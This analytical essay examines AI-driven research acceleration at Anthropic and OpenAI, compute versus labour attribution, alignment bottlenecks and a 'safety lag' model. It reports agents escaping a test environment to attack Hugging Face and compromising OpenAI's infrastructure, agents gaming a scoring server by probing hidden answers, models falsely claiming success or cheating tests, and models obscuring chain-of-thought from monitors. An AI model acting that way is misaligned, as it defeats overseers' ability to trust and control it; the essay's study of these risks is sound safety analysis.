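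Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But METR's own trials showed that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and Kwa's central estimate from the company's code output was only 2.5. If software used to account for half of progress and experiment compute stayed on its earlier path, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress 1.33 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. Either AI helps Anthropic's researchers far more than Kwa estimated, or something besides AI also sped up progress.

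### Who gets the credit

Extra experiment compute is the most obvious possible cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when researchers work faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them or reassign existing ones. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the debate reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but its public statements do not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

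Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to divide the credit for the acceleration between AI and compute. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company can get more chips at a constant price. The most profitable response is to raise experiment compute K-fold as well, so the pace rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, which suits effects that multiply, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Dividing the 80% that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions credits AI with 44% of the whole acceleration and compute with 36%, leaving 20% for other causes.

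The table shows how the result depends on the company's response, assuming that software progress has doubled and that other causes account for a fifth of the increase on a logarithmic scale.

| Experiment compute, relative to its earlier trend | Researcher uplift needed | AI's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 80% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 63% | 17% |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 44% | 36% |

In the last row, compute has fully kept up with researchers. In the middle row, the company has made only a third of that adjustment (again on a logarithmic scale), but compute already gets a noticeable part of the credit.

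Tadepalli considers several ways the argument could fail, and Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, sets them out. The most serious involves the price of chips. A company that wants more experiment compute has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers, and each further chip is likely to cost it more than the last. If a 1% increase in compute raises the cost of the next unit by η percent, AI's share of the joint effect of AI and compute is (0.55 + η)/(1 + η) under the formula. The share is 55% at η = 0 and reaches 80% at about η = 1.3, when every doubling of experiment compute makes the next chip about 2.5 times as expensive.

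One company's purchases would hardly raise a market price that steeply. The cost of taking chips from customers might rise that steeply, since a company can cut the least valuable uses first but soon has to cut valuable ones. Anthropic was already limiting customers' access at busy times in March. It is therefore quite possible that AI's share of the joint effect is more than 55%. But if labour and compute are complements, a researcher without matching compute is worth less, so the company has more reason to pay for the chips. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would then stay below 75% even if the cost quadrupled with every doubling.

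Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if leading companies did not reconsider how they use compute every month.

A much higher weight on labour would also support METR's figure, but the evidence on spending suggests a lower weight. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labour made up about one third of OpenAI's research spending. With exponents of one third for labour and two thirds for compute, and compute fully matched, AI's share of the whole acceleration would fall to 27% and compute's would rise to 53%.

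These conditions are also less favourable to METR than they look. They give AI 80% of the joint effect, but if other causes supply a fifth of the acceleration, AI's share of the whole is only 64%. AI could then account for 80% of the whole in this formula only if experiment compute had not risen above its earlier trend.

Compute can explain an acceleration only if the compute available for experiments began to grow faster than before. Tadepalli's case doesn't establish that it did, which is its main gap. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is very fast, but steady fourfold growth was already part of the earlier pace.

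Anthropic's total compute spending may have accelerated. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, or about $4.5 billion a quarter. If spending had kept growing fourfold a year, it would have been about 1.7 times that quarterly average in the third quarter, but it was more than twice the average. The first-half and third-quarter figures may not cover the same costs, and much of the increase may have gone to serving customers or to training. The increase also came too late to explain an acceleration that began in October 2025.

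Kwa's estimate offers some indirect support for Tadepalli. If software used to account for half of overall progress, an uplift of 2.5 with fully matched compute would make software progress 2.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. That is close to METR's 1.9, whereas the same uplift with compute on its old trend gave only 1.33. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, since all these figures are uncertain and Kwa measured the uplift from a different starting date.

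METR may also have had good reasons for its 80% that no outsider has seen. Cotra says that Anthropic redacted them. Tadepalli suggests, more charitably, that METR may have counted the effect of the added experiment compute as an effect of AI, because the company would have had little use for that compute without AI to supply the ideas and code. If so, the two sides agree on the facts but are answering different questions.

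In the last row of the table, if AI vanished but the company kept all its chips, the pace would drop from 2 to 1.47 times the old one. If AI stayed but experiment compute went back to its earlier trend, the pace would be 1.56. With both changes, it would be 1.15. The total effect of AI's arrival is therefore the difference between 2 and 1.15, but a government considering a limit on experiment compute needs to compare 2 with 1.56.

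Tadepalli concludes that the larger role for compute favours such limits, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, has proposed. This conclusion depends less than Tadepalli implies on whether extra compute caused the recent acceleration. In Greenblatt's formula, halving experiment compute slows software progress by 27% either way. The effect of a limit on compute depends on the formula's exponent of 0.45, and the dispute over METR's 80% provides no new evidence about that exponent.

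Better data could settle the attribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. It includes a snapshot of all three. A single snapshot can't show whether experiments received more chips as researchers became faster. That would require a series that starts before October 2025 and separates experiment compute from training and from the inference that runs the agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures, but during METR's assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

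### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about what its researchers do with AI, but less that directly concerns the pace of progress. It reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of agent running time as one workday. Until June, agents worked fewer hours in total than people.

An agent's hour may contribute much more or much less to research than a researcher's. If the two were equal and interchangeable, total research labour would be 4.1 times what people supply, and Greenblatt's formula would give a pace 2.2 times as fast with the same experiment compute. If an agent's hour contributed a quarter as much as a person's, labour would be 1.8 times as large and the pace 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI does not publish how much researcher time an agent's hour replaces, so the hours alone are a poor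 measure of research output.

Agent use also varies widely among researchers. The median researcher's use would cost over $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. At the 90th percentile, it would cost over $7,000 a day. Fortune (2026) suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents at once, while most use them sparingly and hesitantly. If so, the skill of directing agents is scarce, and OpenAI could get more out of its agents by teaching that skill. But heavy users may have work that agents do well, and their heavier use doesn't prove that they achieve more.

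In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. It rose along with the use of coding agents, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew a great deal over this period. Either could explain the rise, as with Anthropic's acceleration. A count of experiments also doesn't measure how large they were or whether anyone learned anything from them.

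There is clearer evidence that agents have removed one bottleneck at OpenAI. Researchers used to lose time when problems with the company's internal systems made their experiments fail. Several teams held office hours to help them, but attendance has fallen this year, and one team has ended its office hours. Posts in a main internal help channel have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions have moved to. Staff there report that agents are now very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

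Agents do much less of the deciding, which OpenAI still leaves to people. OpenAI sorted the text its researchers' agents produce by type of work, from deciding what to study through to communicating results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since, as have technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remains a tiny fraction of the text, though it would be small in any case because choosing a project takes far fewer words than writing its software.

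From January to July, agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths, but they still needed steering. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI published a second set of measurements on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by then agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

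These results are far below the time horizons of up to 27 hours that METR measured on checkable tasks, which is consistent with Naam's comparison between benchmarks and work inside AI companies. But the two measures differ in more than how realistic the tasks are. OpenAI counts an agent as working unaided only if nobody steps in, and it uses an AI classifier to judge success on ordinary requests.

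A 46% success rate also leaves people plenty to do on longer projects. If a project consists of five such tasks and success on each is independent, agents will complete the whole project unaided only 2% of the time. Agents can still save a great deal of work if people help when the agents get stuck, but the time this takes limits how many projects people can run at once. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish.

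Agents are weak at inference code, even though programming is what they do best elsewhere. Better inference software would let the same chips run more agents, which is one of the efficiency gains that Tadepalli's model of automated research depends on. If agents remain poor at the hardest part of this work, human engineers will continue to limit how fast the software improves. A single failure rate from one company isn't enough to tell how long that will last.

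### A week of restrictions in August

OpenAI's September publication also contains a natural experiment on how quickly a company can reuse its chips. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

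Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

For the other models' 17.2% rise in chips to make up 85% of the Astra class's 59.2% fall, they must have started with about 2.9 times as many chips as the Astra class. Astra-class work therefore started with about a quarter of the total. It lost chips equal to about 15% of the total, and other work gained nearly 13%, so the number of chips used by these workloads fell by only about 2%.

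Researchers evidently had other experiments ready, as one would expect if compute were scarce. OpenAI heard from researchers who had found other uses for the chips. The speed of the shift also weakens the argument that Anthropic might have been too slow to give its faster researchers more compute, though moving chips between models within one kind of research is easier than taking them from customers.

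The experiment has no control group. Teams were still adapting to the July restrictions, so work on other models might have grown that week even without the new rules for Astra. From 20 July to 6 August, most of the Astra-class compute went to testing OpenAI's safety and security improvements. The fall in that compute may partly reflect the end of those tests, and it doesn't measure the effect of interrupting ordinary research on a company's best model.

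Research output may have fallen even though the chips stayed busy. The experiments that took over were presumably ones that researchers had ranked lower, since they weren't already running. If they were just as valuable as the ones they replaced, OpenAI lost the use of about 2% of its chips, which is a 1% slowdown by Greenblatt's formula. If they were worth nothing, the effective loss was 15% and the slowdown was 7%. Both estimates assume that these workloads were all of OpenAI's experiment compute and that a chip was as valuable on Astra as on any other model. Work on the strongest model may well be more valuable, so the slowdown could have been larger.

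A rule that restricts one dangerous model can therefore keep it out of insecure environments, which was OpenAI's purpose in August, without limiting total experiment compute. The company can still use most of its chips to speed up other research.

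## What limits alignment research

When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its researchers soon found other uses for the chips. The company could instead have given those chips to alignment research. How much that would have helped depends on what alignment research is short of.

Alignment research, like capabilities research (the work of making models more able), needs research labour, compute and access to capable models. It also needs ways to check results, scientific understanding, and time for work that has to happen in sequence. Capabilities researchers need these too, but can often manage with less. A higher benchmark score counts as progress even if nobody knows what caused it, and a company can try again after a failed training run.

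Researchers' access to models depends partly on where they work. Anthropic's research fellows, for example, use only open models, which can be far smaller than the company's own. Companies can widen access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. But even people with full access to today's models can't study the much smarter ones that worry alignment researchers most.

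### How much compute goes to safety

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, and that AI-driven research used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The two figures may overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

A share of 6% measures how a company divides its chips between two goals, not how much another chip would add to either, so it doesn't show that safety research is short of compute. A team that lacked good ideas or people to check results might have little use for more chips.

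The figure does show that Anthropic could relieve a shortage without slowing capabilities research much. If the other 94% goes to capabilities, and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on experiment compute applies to both kinds of research, doubling safety's share to 12% would make safety research 37% faster and capabilities research only 3% slower. Nobody has estimated the exponent for alignment, but capabilities research would lose little even if the exponent were much higher. If compute is the binding input for alignment research at Anthropic, the cause is how the company allocates its chips rather than the global supply.

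*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes such a shift for the whole industry, with independent auditors to verify how companies use their chips. In the paper's hypothetical example, the share of a company's compute used for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

Auditors would need a definition of safety work, but Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the line between safety and capabilities research too fuzzy to define exactly. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as safety. Training with human feedback, for instance, makes models behave better but was also essential to the first useful AI assistants. Anthropic's 6% could therefore change considerably under another definition.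 Published data on safety staff and funding are too incomplete even for a rough calculation like this.

### Nine agents on one alignment problem

Some of Anthropic's alignment researchers say they are short of people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. They tested whether AI agents could fill the gap.

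The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one that makes mistakes. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance with correct labels that a training method recovers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

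Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in separate computing environments and shared their findings and code. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. A remote server scored the agents' predictions without showing them the correct answers.

Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the compute for their experiments.

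The comparison favours the agents. The people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions to the server, which let them tune their methods to the test.

Results on new data are more informative. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

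The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe one that had scored only 0.78 on the chat data, so the agents' best method might have done better. They also suspect that their simple way of extracting the model's preferences weakened the result. Still, the production test is the closest to real alignment work, and the agents' $18,000 worth of research hadn't yet produced a measurable benefit there.

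People remained important because they gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

People also had to catch cheating. Some agents trained models with many random seeds and kept those that scored well by chance. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the hidden answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether the code worked, which bypassed both the teacher and the student. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research.

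Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Agents may not be able to take over that work soon, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. But Wen and colleagues still spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with the solutions themselves.

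### Why more results may not mean more knowledge

Checking limits how much agents can help, even when it takes less time than producing the work. Suppose a researcher needs 40 hours to produce a result and 8 to check it. If agents produce the results, the researcher can finish six times as many. If the agents' work is so unfamiliar that checking takes 24 hours, the researcher can finish only twice as many. A researcher who still spends only 8 hours checking each one will finish more results but miss more errors.

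In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine how such errors could make a dangerous model look safe. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that the plan could fail even if the agents doing the research are honest.

Alignment research relies on judgements without clear criteria, on which even experts can be consistently wrong. Capabilities researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. They have to judge how it would behave from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

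They also have to combine evidence that may share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten reassuring papers that all depend on the same theory of how models behave. The table works through this with illustrative numbers, starting with a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model isn't scheming and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. The last column adds a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every paper would be reassuring whether or not the model is scheming.

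| Reassuring papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share a theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

Ninety more papers by agents after the first ten would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If someone showed that the theory had only a 1% chance of being wrong, the same ten papers would bring the risk down to about 1%. Producing papers and testing their shared assumptions are complements, and agents currently seem much better at producing papers.

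Human research has the same problem, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI could make it worse. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a test file in a way that lets the model know it is being tested for scheming. Some future solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

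Most of this is argument rather than measurement. Bowkis and colleagues do cite some troubling error rates. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors, so the figures show that agents can produce misleading work, not how much of it gets past careful reviewers. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* also raises the concern that early successes could make people complacent about handing over more of the research.

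In other sciences, later work often corrects such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, the correction might come only after a company has deployed a dangerous model. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. Companies can eventually tell from revenue and industrial output whether capabilities have improved, and they can recover from most failures.

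Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions, both unproven. Developers could train agents on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. But this training can be no better than the existing tests. Developers could also split a difficult judgement into parts that people can check, for example by having two AIs debate it. Current versions of this approach have no good way to recombine parts that share hidden assumptions.

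### Starting with the work that people can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful because some kinds of alignment research are much harder than others. People can evaluate some kinds with experiments or formal proofs. Carlsmith proposes automating a huge amount of that work and using the results to help automate the conceptual work safely.

Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly for this reason. A method that let strong models learn reliably from weak supervision could help train agents to judge research that has no score. The capacity to check research would then grow with AI labour instead of depending on a fixed number of human reviewers. The failure at production scale means this hasn't happened yet, but one early test of one method is only weak evidence that it can't happen.

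*Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that many alignment research tasks are plausibly ordinary software and machine learning engineering, such as debugging complex code or finding good training data. Agents that speed up this work for capabilities researchers should speed it up for alignment researchers too.

Even so, alignment research could fall behind capabilities research. If easily checked work made up 90% of capabilities research but only 50% of alignment research, agents that did all of it instantly could make capabilities research ten times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast. These shares are invented, but real ones would help settle the argument. A company could estimate the alignment share by sorting its alignment projects by how long people take to check the results.

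Stronger models also make better test subjects. In the nine-agent experiment, ideas that relied on reinforcement learning or on learning from examples in a prompt mostly failed because the models were too small, and they might work on larger ones. But researchers would then also have a more capable model to align.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

More labour helps least when each step depends on the one before. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the problem with a hypothetical project of 1,000 person-years. People can divide 900 of those years into separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

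With enough people, all the pieces can proceed at once and the project takes 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, researchers finish a year early. But if one piece of research completes all 900 divisible years of work and also brings dangerous AI two years closer, alignment is a year late, even though researchers have done 90% of the work. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities.

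Soares also doubts that adding alignment researchers shortens even the current stage of work by much, because talented newcomers tend to start in a new direction instead of speeding up someone else's work. This would mean a low λ in the idea-production equation. At λ = 0.5, a team four times as large would finish in half the time instead of a quarter.

Soares's examples of sequential work include Einstein's development of general relativity. The analogy makes it plausible that some alignment research is also sequential, but it gives little evidence of how much is, or how many years it would take. The nine-agent experiment doesn't test the claim, because a problem that agents can nearly solve in five days can't have required years of sequential thought.

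One commenter asked which of Anthropic's research uses up time in Soares's sense. The commenter took Soares to regard the company's studies of models' internal circuits as mostly divisible work. Such studies could still help with the 900 years and would do harm only if they also brought dangerous AI closer. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* accepts Soares's premise and asks whether researchers could find ways to divide the theoretical work.

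AI could also speed up sequential work by thinking faster. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. Adding agents wouldn't shorten a piece of sequential work that would take a person 25 years, but an agent working ten times as fast would finish it in two and a half. Faster thinking would help much less if the delay came from waiting for experiments or for people to check each step. Agents would also have to be good at deep theoretical work, where mistakes may be especially hard to spot.

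Slowing AI development would provide more time without relying on any of this. Amodei opposes a pause but wants companies to slow down enough to get through this period safely.

### What OpenAI and its chief scientist expect

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities. It added that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, although automated researchers could also work on alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) warned that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general intelligence. By that standard, keeping pace might not be enough.

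Alignment is difficult because smarter models work in situations increasingly unlike their training, and nobody can be sure how they will apply what they learned. This summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Pachocki notes that the agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of their training.

A theory of how training carries over to new situations would let researchers predict such failures. Pachocki says no satisfactory theory exists and one seems unlikely soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. Until then, researchers have to rely on observation, so Pachocki considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves.

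OpenAI's main way of doing this is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But its evaluations show that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

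This is the best evidence that checking limits alignment research at a leading company. OpenAI has plenty of agents, far more compute than most alignment researchers could use, and direct access to its strongest models, yet its main method of checking is getting weaker. Pachocki gives no figures for the decline, but hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal workings can offset some of it. Pachocki also calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol.

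Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular, but it need not be, because a smarter model could help defence and alignment more than it adds to the danger. Pachocki notes that past alignment advances, including chain-of-thought monitoring and training with human feedback, were closely tied to general AI progress. But if checking is the binding input and each new model is harder to check, smarter models could worsen the shortage of checking. Pachocki also calls for slowdowns, and believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

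Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general. That will happen only if companies or governments make further progress conditional on it. In November, Pachocki proposed that companies set shared limits on their models' loss and other measures, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. Loss alone would be an incomplete limit, because it doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning. But under any effective version of the rule, a company that had reached a limit would have to get better at monitoring its models before it could progress further, however many chips it bought.

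## Which lag decides whether safeguards arrive in time

Pachocki's proposed limits would make capabilities wait for monitoring. Without such a rule, a dangerous capability can arrive before anyone has adequate safeguards against it. The gap between the two is the safety lag:

safety lag = T_A − T_C

T_C is the date the dangerous capability arrives, and T_A is the date adequate safeguards arrive. If the lag is negative, the safeguards arrive first.

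### An invented example

If every input is strictly necessary, as in the fixed-proportions case, the last one to arrive sets the date. The years here are made up.

| Input to the capability | Ready in | Input to the safeguards | Ready in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 2026 | Research labour | 2027 |
| Algorithms | 2027 | Compute | 2027 |
| Compute | 2028 | Checking methods | 2030 |
| | | Scientific understanding | 2031 |

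The capability arrives in 2028 and the safeguards in 2031, a lag of three years. Only some changes to the inputs would shorten it.

| Change | T_C | T_A | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| Alignment labour a year sooner | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| Understanding two years sooner | 2028 | 2030 | 2 |
| Understanding two years sooner, checking methods one year sooner | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
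| Compute a year later for everyone | 2029 | 2031 | 2 |

More alignment labour doesn't make the safeguards arrive sooner, because labour would already be ready four years before understanding. If understanding comes two years sooner, the safeguards arrive only one year sooner, because they then have to wait for checking methods.

The compute delay also means that alignment research gets its compute in 2028 instead of 2027. This doesn't set alignment back, because the understanding it needs arrives later still. A three-year delay would close the lag. With a delay of more than four years, compute would become the last input to arrive for alignment too, and any further delay would push both dates back equally.

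Relaxing or restricting an input changes the lag between a capability and its safeguards only if it shifts their arrival dates by different amounts. If better AI agents brought the capability forward by a year and the safeguards by six months, the lag would grow by six months even though alignment research had sped up.

Uncertainty about when the inputs will arrive makes the safeguards later on average. If understanding is equally likely to arrive in 2029 or 2033, its average date is still 2031. But if it arrives in 2029, the safeguards still have to wait until 2030 for checking methods, so their average date is the middle of 2031 instead of the start of 2031. The same effect can delay the capability.

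With σ above zero, extra alignment labour would bring the safeguards forward a little, but the rule about the two dates still holds.

### When alignment needs the dangerous model itself

Alignment researchers may be unable to finish their work until they can study the model that worries them. Suppose they need d years with it. Then

T_A = T_C + d

and the lag is d, whatever T_C is. Delaying compute by one year or ten would leave it unchanged.

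Some of the work can probably start now, while the rest has to wait for the model. In the invented example, the lag would then be the longer of 2031 − T_C and d. If d is two years, delaying the capability by one year cuts the lag from three years to two, and further delay doesn't shorten it. How much a delay can help therefore depends on how much alignment research people can do with weaker models.

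A company could still make d less dangerous by building the model and containing it until the safeguards are ready. But containment is itself a safeguard, so it has to be ready by T_C. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment this summer, so companies can't assume containment will work.

The capable model could also shorten d by doing much of the alignment research. In an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that checking everything the AIs produce slows the work down, but that people who skip the checks may hand the AIs the power to take over.

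Suppose d is 18 months of producing research plus 6 months of checking it. If agents produce the research ten times as fast, d falls from 24 months to 7.8. If the company also skips the checking, d falls to 1.8 months, but nobody knows whether the safeguards work. Wilbin, in a summary of the same interview, warns that competitive pressures could be irresistible once AI is improving itself. A company whose nearest rival was two months behind would be tempted to skip most of the checking.

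A lag of a given length also becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. At twice the old pace, which METR estimates for Anthropic, a lag of 7.8 months allows as much progress as nearly 16 months did before.

### Whether weak links bring harm sooner

Weak links slow economic growth because the gains from automation depend on every necessary task. Jones argues that they may also increase risk. Even if 17 links of a 20-link chain become infinitely strong, the other three still limit its strength, but breaking any one link makes the whole chain useless.

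The difference in timing can be large. Suppose AI masters twenty tasks at random times over 21 years. On average, a harm that requires any one of the tasks becomes possible after one year, while a benefit that requires all of them becomes possible after twenty.

Jones explained how this changed his outlook in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) introduced for Stanford's business school. The simulations reassured him at first, because if weak links delayed the benefits of AI for decades, they might also delay an AI-designed virus. He now worries more than he did a year ago, partly because Anthropic's Mythos already seems able to hack computers as well as the best people can. An AI with that skill could help someone attack the electricity grid or erase a bank's balances, even if it could do few other jobs.

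An attack also has weak links. Jones concedes in the interview that making a virus might require a laboratory and that most designs would probably fail, but replies that an attacker could ask for a hundred designs. Whether that helps depends on why the designs fail. If an attack has five necessary steps and each succeeds half the time, one attempt has a 3% chance of success, while a hundred independent attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. But if the attackers can't do the laboratory work, all hundred attempts will fail for that same reason.

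Jones's argument is therefore strongest for hacking, where most steps happen on a computer and AI may soon do them all. It's weaker for attacks that need materials, equipment and practical skill. The target also matters, since a bank with good offline records could restore its customers' balances. For each type of attack, T_C is the date when attackers get their last missing input. Danger to society begins at the earliest of these dates.

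Governments can also use the attackers' weak links. Stricter control of laboratory supplies, for example, could delay a biological attack without slowing AI or alignment research. T_C for that danger would then come later while T_A stayed the same, which would shorten the lag.

According to the blog Future Economist, the early arrival of harms is another reason to spend more on AI safety, which Jones has advocated. In a May 2026 talk, Jones used a common method for pricing risk. If people value their lives at $10 million, each would pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that justifies spending about 5% of GDP every year. Jones considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American GDP, easy to justify.

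Jones notes that the calculation leaves out how effectively the money would reduce the risk. In the invented example, spending it on more alignment labour would achieve nothing, but spending it on getting checking methods and understanding sooner would be worthwhile. Jones also raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to subsidise safety. Such a tax could shorten the lag by delaying the capability and bringing the safeguards forward, provided that money can buy the inputs that alignment lacks.

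### How a delay can make later progress abrupt

Holding back one input doesn't stop the others from accumulating. An overhang is a stock of one input that builds up unused while another input is binding. When the binding input becomes available, that stock comes into use all at once.

Suppose experiment compute and research labour both start at 1 and double every year, with a σ of 0.5 and equal weights. After three years, research is eight times as fast. If a government instead holds experiment compute at 1 for those three years and then lifts the limit, labour still grows eightfold, but research is only 1.8 times as fast by the end of that period.

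The effect of lifting the limit depends on what happened to the chips. The table's last column shows the delay to a capability that would otherwise have taken three years of this research.

| Supply of chips during the limit | Pace just before it ends | Pace just after | Delay to the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep adding chips for other uses | 1.8 | 8 | 7 months |
| Companies add no chips | 1.8 | 1.8 | 20 months |

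In the first case, companies use the extra chips to serve customers and move them back to experiments when the limit ends, so a three-year restriction causes a delay of only seven months. In the second case, they have to start adding chips again, so there is no sudden increase and the delay is nearly three times as long.

The seven extra months are also distributed unevenly. Under the limit, companies take three years to do research that would otherwise take two, so alignment researchers gain a year with the weaker models. The last stretch before the dangerous capability then takes seven months instead of twelve, so the researchers lose five months with the strongest models. If their work depends on those models, the limit could leave them worse prepared.

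These numbers don't account for ideas getting harder to find, and they depend on companies continuing to buy chips they can't use for experiments. Investors might refuse to pay for those chips. A government could also lift the limit gradually, so that research would speed up over a year or two instead of overnight.

Still, the first case is realistic enough to matter, because companies can reassign chips within days. Limiting how companies use chips therefore leaves a larger overhang than limiting how many they get. But limiting the number of chips also leaves customers and alignment researchers with less compute.

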